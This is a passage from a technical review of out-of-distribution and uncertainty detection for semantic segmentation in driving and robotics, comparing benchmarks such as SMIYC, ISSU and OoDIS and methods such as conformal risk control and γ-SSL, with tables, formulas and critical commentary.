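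Mu and colleagues argue that a network trained on pasted-in objects learns to look for unusual textures, so it may miss a familiar object in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. To counter this, they created over 6,000 training images by moving objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes onto the road. The resulting method, LARAD, has the highest AP on the anomaly track in their comparison, but its 90.6% on the obstacle track is lower than the scores of several older methods. On a version of LostAndFound from another benchmark, it scores 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute this to very small, isolated obstacles, which are harder for LARAD to find because it relies on the layout of the scene.

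### Indian roads and a dashcam

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, presents ISSU, a 2025 dataset of Indian street scenes that tests whether the best methods from SMIYC still work in more difficult surroundings. It has 3,436 training images without unknown objects and two test sets with them. The first test set has 980 images collected the same way as the training images, and the second has 1,140 labelled frames from a consumer dashcam. The unknown objects include tyres, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes, often in dense traffic.

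The benchmark includes training images, so researchers can train the same method on Indian roads or on Cityscapes and compare the results on the same test images. The table shows AP and FPR95 for the road area only. RbA and UNO were trained with pasted-in objects, and PixOOD was trained without them.

| Training images and test set | RbA | UNO | PixOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indian roads, first test set | 95.8 / 1.7 | 94.0 / 1.2 | 93.1 / 4.3 |
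| Cityscapes, first test set | 76.1 / 68.9 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 92.3 / 5.1 |
| Indian roads, dashcam | 57.2 / 33.7 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 83.1 / 10.1 |
| Cityscapes, dashcam | 37.9 / 87.9 | 49.1 / 90.5 | 84.3 / 10.8 |

When trained on images from Indian roads, the methods score as high on the first test set as on SMIYC, so neither dense traffic nor a wide range of unknown objects is enough to make them fail. But when RbA is trained on Cityscapes instead, its AP falls by 20 points, and it has to flag more than two-thirds of the normal road to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. Switching to dashcam footage lowers its AP even more. This supports the view that the methods detect unknown objects well only where the rest of the scene resembles their training images.

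FPR95 somewhat overstates the damage because it depends on the hardest objects. Laskar and colleagues also measured how many unknown pixels a method detects when it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the familiar ones. Over the whole image on the first test set, UNO detected 97% after training on Indian roads and 79% after training on Cityscapes. At that false-alarm rate, the Cityscapes-trained version could not distinguish about a fifth of the unknown pixels from the unfamiliar street.

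The change of training images hardly affects PixOOD. This is the best evidence in the comparison that a pretrained encoder can help a method generalise, though Vojíř and Matas worked on both the method and the dataset. The result also holds only for the road. Over the whole image, the version of PixOOD designed for that task falls from 50.5% to 26.6% on the first test set, and RbA falls from 79.1% to 56.4%. Laskar and colleagues suggest that the change affects results on the road less because roads look much the same everywhere.

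The dashcam results are harder to interpret. Laskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the lower image quality, but the videos also come from different drives. Unknown objects also cover only 1.2% of the image in the videos, compared with 2.2% in the first test set, and a smaller share tends to lower AP even if a score works equally well.

Poor light raised FPR95 far more than it lowered AP. In the first test set, with RbA trained on Indian roads and scored on the whole image, AP fell from 79.6% by day to 75.4% in low light, which here includes rain and fog, while FPR95 rose from 3.4% to 74.4%. Most unknown objects were still easy to find, but the last few became very hard to separate from the background.

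RbA also does worse on small objects. Laskar and colleagues divided the objects into four size groups and calculated RbA's F1 for each. It was 71% for large objects but 12% for the smallest group, even after they excluded objects smaller than 7 by 7 pixels. Objects that look small in the image are often far away, so a vehicle that detected them would still have time to react.

### Separate objects instead of pixels

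*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled the two SMIYC datasets and a version of LostAndFound to give each unknown object its own outline and box. A method now has to detect three sheep as three separate objects, not just mark a patch of the image as strange. This helps a robot track each animal and predict where it will go.

The best of the three methods tested, UGainS, builds on RbA. It takes points from the regions that RbA marks as uncertain and passes them to a general-purpose segmentation model, which outlines the object at each point. On the obstacle track, where RbA reaches an AP of 95.1% for pixels, UGainS reaches 27.2% for objects. Across all three datasets, its AP averages 25.2% for outlines and 11.1% for boxes.

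The pixel and object figures aren't directly comparable, although both are called average precision. The object version counts a prediction as correct only if it overlaps the real object enough, and it averages over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. A robot that has to stop may not need an exact outline, or a separate detection for each of two neighbouring sheep.

Strict requirements for outlines only partly explain the low scores. Even when only 50% overlap is required, UGainS gets 46.5% on the obstacle track, where most scenes contain one or two objects and there are few flocks to separate into individual objects. Nekrasov and colleagues found that it also produces many false detections. As in ISSU, the methods have the most trouble with small objects. The AP of UGainS is 8.5% for objects smaller than 1,000 pixels, compared with 34.4% for those between 1,000 and 10,000 pixels.

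### A cheaper score for mobile robots

Few mobile robots can run the large networks at the top of these rankings. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) proposes a score that needs only one pass through an ordinary segmentation network and no pasted-in objects.

It combines two quantities. The first, based on an existing method called NECO, is the share of a pixel's feature that lies along the main directions in which the training features vary:

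$$\text{NECO} = \frac{\lVert P(h-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $h$ is the pixel's feature, $\mu$ is the average training feature, $P$ is the projection onto the main directions, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low share suggests an unfamiliar pixel, but an unknown object whose feature lies along those directions would look familiar.

The second quantity, the energy score, can help in that case because it depends on the size of the network's raw scores $l_k$. With a temperature of 1, it is

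$$E = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{l_k}$$

Softmax turns raw scores of 1, 2 and 4 into the same probabilities as −5, −4 and −2, but the first set has an energy of 4.17 and the second has an energy of −1.83. In this version of the score, low energy suggests an unfamiliar pixel. Zhang and colleagues use only familiar images to put NECO and energy on a common scale, then weight them 60% and 40%.

The experiment used miniMUAD, a small subset of the MUAD driving dataset, with images reduced to 256 by 512 pixels. The score separated unknown objects from familiar pixels with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for NECO alone, 0.817 for energy alone, and 0.812 for the predictive entropy of an ensemble. A robot could therefore rank pixels better with one network than with an ensemble of several.

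The ensemble was still better for a very cautious robot, because it raised fewer false alarms when the threshold had to catch 98% of the unknown pixels. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some difficult familiar pixels have unusual energy scores and that a threshold this strict flags many of them.

The improvement is modest, and it comes from one small dataset that Zhang and colleagues chose partly because it limits extreme weather and lighting. They report AUROC instead of average precision, so their result can't be compared with the SMIYC rankings. They also didn't measure how long a robot's computer takes to calculate the score.

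### One strange thing in a familiar street

These benchmarks show that a suitable method can spot a strange object in an otherwise familiar scene, but not how often it would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive. Every photograph in the anomaly track contains an unknown object, whereas a delivery robot might go for days without encountering one. Even a low false-positive rate could then produce far more false alarms than real ones.

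They also do not test whether a method can notice that the whole scene is unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues chose to focus on unknown objects that cover a small part of the image, and they contrast this with WildDash, a benchmark that includes completely unsuitable images, such as pictures of a beach.

Their labelling rules can penalise a method for flagging an unfamiliar scene. A car counts as familiar even if it looks unlike any car in Cityscapes, so flagging it is a false positive. PixOOD loses points on the anomaly track partly because, according to Vojíř and colleagues, it flags familiar classes that look very different, as well as mountains and forests, which the Cityscapes labels don't include. For a robot trained in a city, a sudden view of mountains could be a useful warning that it has gone somewhere new.

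Chan and colleagues also collected 85 obstacle images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms. They left these out of their main experiments because the scenes differed too much from the training data.

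## Experiment: changed weather, light, cities and cameras

Fog, nightfall or a new country can change every part of an image at once. When this happens, an uncertainty score should still rank wrong pixels as less certain than right ones within each image. It should also rise across whole images, so that the robot can detect that it has left familiar conditions. A score can do one of these well and fail at the other, and most experiments test only the ranking.

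### Three networks on four datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested three networks trained on Cityscapes. The test images came from new cities in Cityscapes and from three other driving datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-eastern Germany, and BDD from the United States and Israel. They scored each pixel's uncertainty by its Mahalanobis distance from the training pixels of its predicted class, computed from the network's 19 class outputs instead of its internal features.

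The experiment measures error as *risk*, which is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted and correct regions (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). Suppose a network labels 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 road pixels. The overlap is 80/120, or 67%, so the risk is 33%. Risk is usually higher than the share of pixels with a wrong label.

Henriksson and colleagues set an example safety requirement of at most 15% risk with at least half of the pixels kept. The table gives results for the network that handled the shift best, a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet101 encoder.

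| Test images | Risk with all pixels kept | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19.1% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation set | 25.3% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 31.2% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD, United States | 42.6% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD, Israel | 42.7% | 0.69 | 0.07% |

With half of the pixels kept, the risk is 15.2% on A2D2, which just misses the requirement, and 28.6% on BDD. Discarding the other half therefore halves the risk on A2D2 but reduces it by only about a third on BDD.

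These are best-case results, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in each test image, a procedure they call infeasible for a system in use. With PSPNet, one of the other networks, a stricter threshold rejected more pixels but raised the risk on several datasets. PSPNet had been the most accurate of the three networks on Cityscapes, so its accuracy there didn't reveal this problem.

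Unfamiliar scenery explains only part of the drop. Some BDD cameras don't face straight ahead. A2D2 also divides some Cityscapes classes more finely, for example by separating drivable cobblestone from ordinary road, so some of the errors counted on A2D2 may come from different class definitions.

### The conformal guarantee

A risk–coverage curve describes past test images. *Conformal* methods go further and offer a guarantee about new ones. Developers set aside labelled images that the network did not train on, called calibration images, and use them to choose a threshold. Mossina (2024), in *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, writes the guarantee as

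$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\bigl(C_{\hat\lambda}(X_{\text{test}}),\, Y_{\text{test}}\bigr)\right] \le \alpha$$

Here $X_{\text{test}}$ is a new image and $Y_{\text{test}}$ is its correct labels. $C_{\hat\lambda}$ is the method's output at the chosen threshold $\hat\lambda$, the loss $\ell$ measures how bad that output is, and $\alpha$ is a limit the developers set. On average, the loss is at most $\alpha$.

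One recipe, conformal risk control, accepts a threshold if

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration images and $\hat R$ is the average loss on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 20%, $\hat R$ may be at most 19.2%. The small margin allows for the new image turning out as badly as possible.

The guarantee holds even if the network or the score is poor, since a poor score only makes the method more cautious. But it requires *exchangeability*, which means that if someone shuffled the new image in with the calibration images, nothing about the images would reveal which one was new. A night image among 99 daytime calibration images doesn't meet this requirement.

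*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a result on how much the guarantee weakens when the new data differ from the calibration data. The limit on the loss rises in proportion to the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If all the calibration images show daylight and all the new ones show night, this distance is 1, its maximum, and the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

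The actual loss can be much smaller. Taylor and colleagues measured it for an object detector, which draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. They set its threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, and at night it missed 28% to 36%. New thresholds, set on night images, brought the misses back within 20% but didn't make the detector itself any better at night, and it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The robot would also have to identify the conditions to choose the right threshold, and the group's camera-based weather estimators couldn't isolate fog.

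Badjie, Cecílio and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, applied conformal thresholds to segmentation. They recorded street scenes in Lisbon from bicycles and trained three networks, based on DINOv2, Mask2Former and SegFormer, to separate path, object and background. For each predicted class, their method picks the loosest threshold that keeps the share of wrong pixels among the accepted calibration pixels within the target. They repeated the evaluation on COCO photographs, with the classes person, car, bus and background.

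The error rate among accepted pixels, averaged over every possible share of pixels kept, roughly doubled from 0.25–0.30% in Lisbon to 0.50–0.65% on COCO. Some classes did far worse. With a target of 1%, 13% to 19% of accepted car and bus pixels were wrong, even though the method kept only 1.5% to 4% of the pixels in those classes. For people, it kept 22% to 30% of the pixels, and 7% to 9% of those were wrong.

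Badjie and colleagues conclude that shift weakens both uncertainty filtering and conformal risk control. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show by how much:

- They can't have carried the car and bus thresholds over from Lisbon, because the Lisbon labels have no such classes.
- Some classes missed the target in Lisbon too. For the SegFormer network, the reported error among accepted path pixels was 98%, against a target of 1%.
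- The COCO figures conflict with one another. The paper gives the DINOv2 network a pixel accuracy of 83.5%, but the accuracies it lists for the separate classes imply about 43%. The same calculation reproduces the reported accuracy for Lisbon, so the method of calculation is probably not at fault.

The guarantee is also weaker for pixels than for images. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so a million pixels from ten images provide much less evidence than a million independent ones. Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but the share of wrong pixels among the accepted ones can rise if a stricter threshold mostly rejects correct pixels.

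### Does a large pretrained network do better?

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* tests a network that combines a new decoder with the encoder from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model pretrained on a very large collection of images. The paper trains the network on Cityscapes and tests it on Cityscapes scenes with synthetic rain or fog. It compares the ordinary network with four ways of estimating uncertainty. The best of the four was generally a *sub-ensemble*, in which ten decoders share one encoder.

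| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean overlap with correct regions, ordinary network | 76.6% | 46.7% | 54.0% |
| Certain pixels that are right, ordinary network | 92.6% | 92.7% | 89.5% |
| Wrong pixels that are uncertain, ordinary network | 76.2% | 80.9% | 80.1% |
| Certain pixels that are right, sub-ensemble | 96.9% | 92.7% | 93.4% |
| Wrong pixels that are uncertain, sub-ensemble | 91.7% | 83.2% | 89.5% |

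The ordinary network's mean overlap falls by 30 points in rain, but its labels for the pixels it treats as certain are correct as often as before. Mean overlap gives every class equal weight, so the fall may come from small classes such as poles while the network still labels the road correctly.

However, the study counts a pixel as uncertain if its score is above the median for its own image, so half the pixels in every image count as uncertain, whatever the weather. If fog doubled the score of every pixel, the last four rows of the table would not change. These results show that the score still ranks pixels usefully within an image, but they can't show whether the network would detect fog.

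The sub-ensemble is also slow, taking 315 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 59 for the ordinary network. All the uncertainty results come from the "tiny" version of the SAM2 encoder. The study reports the same trends for larger versions, but it doesn't measure the uncertainty of a network without SAM2, so it can't show how much SAM2 contributed to these results.

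*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) compares uncertainty across different encoders, in networks ranging from a small ResNet-18 to large transformers. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, then tested on images of Indian streets and on ACDC, a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The newer networks labelled the test images much better, and their advantage grew as the images differed more from the training data.

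Their confidence estimates did not improve to match. In a well-calibrated network, for example, 90% of the pixels labelled with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration error rose roughly 40-fold from Cityscapes to ACDC for both old and new networks. *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* (2021) reports a smaller increase, from 1.49 to 9.55, for a network trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that ensembles improve the labels on corrupted Cityscapes images but don't reliably correct the calibration. If a robot trusts every pixel above a fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence, the accuracy of those pixels may therefore be very different in a snowstorm.

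de Jorge and colleagues also tested the second job directly, by using the average confidence of each image to separate Cityscapes images from the shifted ones. The small ResNet-18 did best, and the more accurate networks generally did worse. A likely explanation is that a robust network remains confident in a new place because it still labels much of the scene correctly. Within images, the pattern was different. The newer networks ranked their errors worse than a ResNet baseline on Cityscapes but better under strong shift.

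So a better encoder may help a robot find its errors in an unfamiliar place, as DINOv2 seemed to do in the SAX tests, but make it harder to tell from the network's confidence that the place is unfamiliar. The second effect is still a guess for the newest encoders, because de Jorge and colleagues didn't test SAM2 or DINOv2.

### Hands beside an industrial robot

A robot arm in a workshop has a much narrower domain than a car, but people work within its reach. In *Testing human-hand segmentation on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in human–robot interactions*, Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used ensembles of four networks to find hands next to such an arm. They trained a separate ensemble on each of four existing datasets, then tested the ensembles on new images of one or two operators. Some of these images had conditions missing from the training data, such as gloves, motion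 blur or rare gestures like interlocked fingers.

For each image, the uncertainty score is the average entropy of the pixels that the ensemble labels as hand. The threshold is set by a standard rule for outliers: the upper quartile of the scores on the training dataset's validation images, plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles. If the middle half of the validation images scored between 0.12 and 0.16, the threshold would be 0.22. The threshold is therefore fixed before the robot encounters anything new, as it would have to be in practice.

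The table compares two of the training datasets. HAGS shows hands near industrial robots, while EgoHands shows everyday activities filmed with a head-mounted camera. Each cell gives the overlap between predicted and real hands, then the share of images that the ensemble flagged as untrustworthy.

| Test condition | Trained on HAGS | Trained on EgoHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One operator | 0.48 / 0% (familiar) | 0.36 / 0% (familiar) |
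| One operator, gloves | 0.47 / 0% (familiar) | 0.18 / 20% |
| Two operators | 0.36 / 75% | 0.31 / 8% (familiar) |
| Two operators, gloves | 0.35 / 65% | 0.12 / 41% |
| Two operators, rare gestures | 0.24 / 98% | 0.05 / 51% |
| Two operators, gloves and rare gestures | 0.23 / 97% | 0.06 / 18% |
| Motion blur | 0.28 / 50% | 0.10 / 4% |

The ensemble trained on industrial data flagged at least half of the images in every unfamiliar condition. Warnings were more important for the EgoHands ensemble, which barely found the hands, but it flagged far fewer images, including only 4% of the blurred ones.

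The choice of score may partly explain this failure. The score covers only pixels that the ensemble labels as hand, so a person's hand that the ensemble misses completely adds nothing to the score and could fail to trigger the alarm.

The absence of false alarms for HAGS also offers limited reassurance. "Familiar" refers only to conditions such as gloves and the number of people, and the workshop was new to every ensemble. Even in the familiar conditions, the overlap between predicted and real hands was below 0.5, and the ensemble flagged none of those images. For a robot that has to avoid hands, many of these images would count as errors that the ensemble missed.

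Each condition had only 20 images, so one image accounts for five percentage points. The two ensembles also received images from different cameras, a head-mounted one for EgoHands and a fixed one at the side for HAGS, so training data isn't the only difference between them.

### From pixel scores to an alarm

To decide whether it has left its domain, a robot has to reduce hundreds of thousands of pixel scores to a single answer. The first step is to combine the scores within an image, most simply by averaging them. Averaging works for a change that affects the whole scene, but it can hide a small one. When a second operator appeared in the HAGS tests, the average entropy rose from 0.23 to 0.31 over the predicted hands, but only from 0.195 to 0.204 over the whole image.

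The second step is to combine images. Henriksson and colleagues point out that a dataset can be OOD as a whole even when individual images are hard to judge. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (Sämann and Gross, 2023) shows how much averaging over images can help.

They took a trained segmentation network, froze it and added a second decoder that reconstructs the camera image from the encoder's features. Both decoders trained only on computer-generated street scenes at dawn, so the second one should reconstruct other conditions less accurately. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

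$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels (dB), and a worse reconstruction gives a lower value. This score needs the extra decoder and doesn't use the class probabilities at all.

Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 dB, while most images of other conditions, such as winter, night, fog and rain, scored between 13 and 20 dB. A single image at 19 dB could therefore belong to either group. When Sämann and Gross averaged the scores over 50 images, the two groups separated completely.

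Averaging helps because random differences between images partly cancel out. If single scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two images have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $\tau$ images has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (\tau - 1)\rho}{\tau}}$$

The standard deviation of the average score over 50 independent images is about a seventh of $\sigma$. If the images have a correlation of 0.5, it is still 71% of $\sigma$. Consecutive video images look alike, so averaging 50 of them reduces the noise much less than averaging 50 independent ones. Averaging also won't remove the effect of a long stretch of wet road that lowers the score of every image.

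The complete separation is also based on few cases, because the 1,775 dawn test images make only about 35 groups of 50. Even if these groups were independent, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 8% and still plausibly produce no false alarms in 35 groups. The images were 0.2 seconds apart, so each group covers 10 seconds, and a rate of 8% would mean a false alarm about every two minutes.

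The score also did not predict how well the network labelled an image. Among individual dawn images, better reconstructions went with very slightly better labels, but in the other conditions they went with worse labels. The method detects a change in conditions, which may or may not cause labelling errors.

Waiting for 50 images takes 5 seconds if a camera supplies 10 images a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 69 metres in that time. At the rate in the experiment, the car would travel 139 metres. Sämann and Gross expect a higher frame rate to shorten the wait, but the gain may be smaller than calculated here, because images taken closer together are also more alike. A delivery robot at 6 km/h travels only about 8 metres in 5 seconds.

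Deciding from single images avoids the delay but produces many more false alarms. At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every 10 seconds on average. To reduce that to one every 10 hours of driving, the robot could wrongly flag only 1 in 360,000 images.

A compromise would be to raise the alarm when at least 5 of the last 10 images exceed the threshold. If each familiar image had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a set of 10 would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of causing a false alarm. The alarm could come after half a second, or 7 metres at 50 km/h. In practice, false alarms come in bursts. For example, a reflection that stays in view for one second could push all 10 images over the threshold.

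How long a robot can wait for an alarm depends on what has changed. Fog often lasts for minutes, so an alarm after 5 seconds is still useful if the robot is moving slowly enough, but a horse may have crossed the road by then.

### Why the results differ so much

The SAM2 study and Henriksson and colleagues both report results with half of the pixels kept. In synthetic rain, about 7% of those pixels were wrong, while on BDD the risk was 29%. These are different measures, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Synthetic rain leaves the streets, camera and labelling rules unchanged from training, whereas BDD changes both the streets and the camera.

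Training data seems to matter at least as much as the type of score. Training on industrial images helped the hand ensembles find hands and flag their own failures, much as training on the more varied BDD images helped in the SAX tests. Scores tend to work when the training images already cover part of what is new, and to fail when almost everything is new, which is when a robot most needs them.

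The detector's purpose also determines what counts as a failure. If a detector of unknown objects flags an ordinary Indian road, as in the ISSU tests, that is a false alarm, but a monitor for unfamiliar surroundings would be right to flag it.

The studies may differ most in how they choose a threshold. Henriksson and colleagues searched for the best threshold for each image, and the SAM2 study reset it to each image's median. Both choices remove the overall rise in uncertainty that would reveal a change of domain. Jalayer and colleagues fixed the threshold using familiar data, and the share of unfamiliar images they detected ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the training dataset and the condition.

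## Networks trained to recognise unfamiliar scenes

Standard training does not reward a segmentation network for separating familiar pixels from unfamiliar ones, so any ability to do so is a by-product. A group at the University of Oxford has tried to train networks specifically to do this. Its methods all learn from unlabelled images outside the labelled dataset, but the sources of those images differ greatly between methods.

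### Street scenes against everything else

In *Fool Me Once*, Williams, Gadd and colleagues (2021) used ImageNet, a huge collection of general photographs, for unfamiliar images and street images from Cityscapes and BDD for familiar ones. A robot often meets something strange in an otherwise ordinary scene, so they pasted pieces of images from each group into images from the other.

A network trained to recognise unfamiliar content pasted into street scenes could succeed just by looking for the edges of the pasted pieces. To prevent this, the edges were blurred and the colours were matched to the background. Pieces of street scenes were also pasted into other street scenes, so that an edge did not by itself indicate unfamiliar content.

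They then trained the network with a *contrastive* loss, which compares features with one another. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the features of two street pixels, the penalty for that pair is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_a \cdot z_b/\tau)}{\sum_{c \neq a} \exp(z_a \cdot z_c/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers the other features in the batch, from both street scenes and ImageNet. The penalty falls as street features move closer together and as ImageNet features move away from them. Nothing pulls the ImageNet features towards one another, since a teapot and a coral reef have no reason to look alike.

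Some ImageNet photographs show things also found in streets, such as cars. The loss therefore excludes the 20% of ImageNet features that most resemble street features. Finally, a small extra decoder learns to turn the features into an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each pixel. This decoder adds little computation.

The first test used objects from COCO pasted into street images. The flagged regions overlapped with the pasted objects by 51%, compared with 16% for the softmax score. The harder test used 1,000 real photographs from WildDash. After each method had rejected the 40% of pixels it scored as most unfamiliar, the mean overlap between predicted and correct regions was about 20 percentage points higher for the contrastive network than for the alternatives. The alternatives had to reject 70% to 80% of the pixels to match it.

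The comparison with softmax is somewhat unfair, because Williams and colleagues picked the 1,000 images that the softmax baseline had labelled worst. That choice doesn't explain why the contrastive network also beat other networks trained on ImageNet. Many of those had clearly beaten softmax on the pasted objects but did no better than softmax on WildDash, so success with pasted objects is a poor predictor of success on real roads.

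### A score for "none of these"

Most ImageNet photographs are easy to distinguish from street scenes because they look nothing like them. In his thesis, Williams argues that a network learns a more robust boundary from images that are only slightly unfamiliar. The group's next method, γ-SSL, therefore replaces ImageNet with unlabelled driving images from the target domain. A single image from the New Forest might contain an ordinary car, an unusual hedge and a horse, with no labels to show which are unfamiliar.

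γ-SSL compares each pixel's feature with the class prototypes and adds one more score, $\gamma$, for "no known class". Earlier, a horse pixel with similarities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0 got a 93% probability of being a person. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and the same temperature of 0.07, the result is very different:

| | Similarity or γ | Exponential after dividing by 0.07 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
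| Person | 0.30 | 72.7 | 5.4% |
| Vegetation | 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.3% |
| Road | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| No known class | 0.50 | 1,265 | 94.2% |

The pixel that closely resembled a person, with similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.65, still gets 93% for "person" and less than 0.2% for "no known class". Ordinary softmax gave the two pixels identical probabilities. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the network treats a pixel as certain only if its feature lies within 60 degrees of a prototype.

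### Choosing γ without labels

Developers with labelled images could choose the $\gamma$ that best separates correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones. Williams and colleagues had no labels for the target domain, so they used agreement instead.

One method makes two altered versions of each unlabelled image. One version is an enlarged crop of the other, with different colours. The network labels both versions, and the method checks, pixel by pixel, whether the labels match where the versions overlap. The assumption is that matching labels are usually right. If the network labels a patch "terrain" in one version and "vegetation" in the other, at least one of those labels must be wrong.

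The method then sets $\gamma$ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share of pixels on which the two versions agree. Here is an invented example with five pixels:

| Pixel | Highest similarity | Do the labels match? | Result with γ at 0.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road ahead | 0.92 | Yes | Certain |
| Parked car | 0.81 | Yes | Certain |
| Hedge | 0.64 | No | Certain |
| Distant pavement | 0.55 | Yes | Uncertain |
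| Horse | 0.30 | No | Uncertain |

The labels match for three of the five pixels, so $\gamma$ must be chosen to make three pixels certain, though not necessarily the same three. Here, the hedge counts as certain although its labels disagree, and the distant pavement counts as uncertain although its labels match.

Training then tries to increase agreement, but only on the certain pixels. If $M_i$ is 1 for a certain pixel and 0 for an uncertain one, the loss is

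$$L_c = \frac{\sum_i M_i\, \mathcal{H}\bigl(p'_i,\, p_i\bigr)}{\sum_i M_i}$$

where $p'_i$ and $p_i$ are the class probabilities from the two versions and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, which is low when both versions confidently favour the same class. This pulls certain features towards their nearest prototype and leaves the uncertain ones behind. The gap between the two groups grows, which makes $\gamma$ a better dividing line in the next round.

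Agreement is an imperfect substitute for correctness. If the network labels a horse "person" in both versions, the horse still counts towards the share that agrees. The method depends on correct agreement being more common than such errors, so the network first trains on the labelled images to give it a reasonable start.

### How the training can collapse

A network can easily make its labels for two versions of any image agree by giving every pixel the same label. Williams and colleagues found that when only the agreement loss updated the network, the features from the target domain tended to collapse onto a few prototypes, so the labels agreed almost perfectly but were nearly meaningless.

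They added two losses to prevent this. One spreads the features of the unlabelled images over the surface of a sphere by penalising each pair according to its distance:

$$L_u \propto \sum_{i \neq j} \exp\bigl(-2\,\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\bigr)$$

Two identical features contribute 1 to this sum, while two at right angles contribute only 0.02. Because the features have to spread out, the network can place only some of them near a prototype. The other loss pushes each class prototype away from its nearest neighbour. Training keeps the usual loss on labelled images throughout, so that the network can still recognise the classes.

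The two versions of the image also get their labels in different ways, one from the prototypes and the other from an ordinary output layer. When Williams and colleagues used the same kind of output for both, the network nearly always collapsed, with every feature near the prototype for "road".

One of these collapsed networks had a misclassification detection accuracy of 90.2% in the Highlands, far above the 78.1% of the best working version. It scored this high because it mislabelled at least nine pixels in ten and marked every pixel as uncertain. Williams and colleagues discounted the result because no pixels were both correct and certain, so a robot could not have used any of them.

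### Results against the standard scores

The main experiment used the same labelled Cityscapes images and British test images as the standard scores. Williams and colleagues trained a separate γ-SSL network for each place, using unlabelled images from that place. For the New Forest and the Highlands, they also tried training in stages, starting with unlabelled images from London, which looks more like Cityscapes. The table gives the AUROC for separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones.

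| Trained on labelled Cityscapes images | London | New Forest | Highlands | KITTI | BDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best standard score (dropout) | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.735 | 0.864 | 0.801 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.835 |
| γ-SSL, trained in stages | not applicable | 0.880 | 0.859 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Gain of the better γ-SSL version | 0.140 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.034 |

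The paper reports relative gains, so its 19% gain in London is a rise from 0.755 to 0.895. Its headline gain of 10.7% in the Highlands is the staged version's improvement over a simpler version of γ-SSL, which scored 0.776. The staged version's gain over the best standard score is 17%.

The gain is small in Karlsruhe (KITTI), where dropout already worked well. It is also small on BDD, although the network labelled BDD more accurately than the New Forest. Williams and colleagues suspect that a varied target domain is harder to learn from than a narrow one. If so, this is a drawback for robots that may encounter many kinds of surroundings.

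The earlier calculation of how many trusted pixels are wrong can be repeated for γ-SSL, again at the threshold with the highest misclassification detection accuracy:

| Share of certain pixels that are wrong | London | New Forest | Highlands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 29% | 32% | 41% |
| γ-SSL | 13% | 16% | 30% |
| γ-SSL, trained in stages | not applicable | 10–18% | 15–22% |

The last row contains ranges because the paper doesn't give the staged networks' labelling accuracy. The other published figures are consistent only if that accuracy was between about 53% and 57% in the Highlands, compared with 39% for the standard network. Even in the best case, about one trusted pixel in seven would be wrong, which is far better than two in five but still a lot for a vehicle with nothing else to rely on.

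γ-SSL needs only one pass per image. On a data-centre graphics processor it handled 183 images per second, slightly more than the plain network's 159. On a laptop's main processor, both managed only about 1.5 per second, so a robot without a graphics processor would struggle with either.

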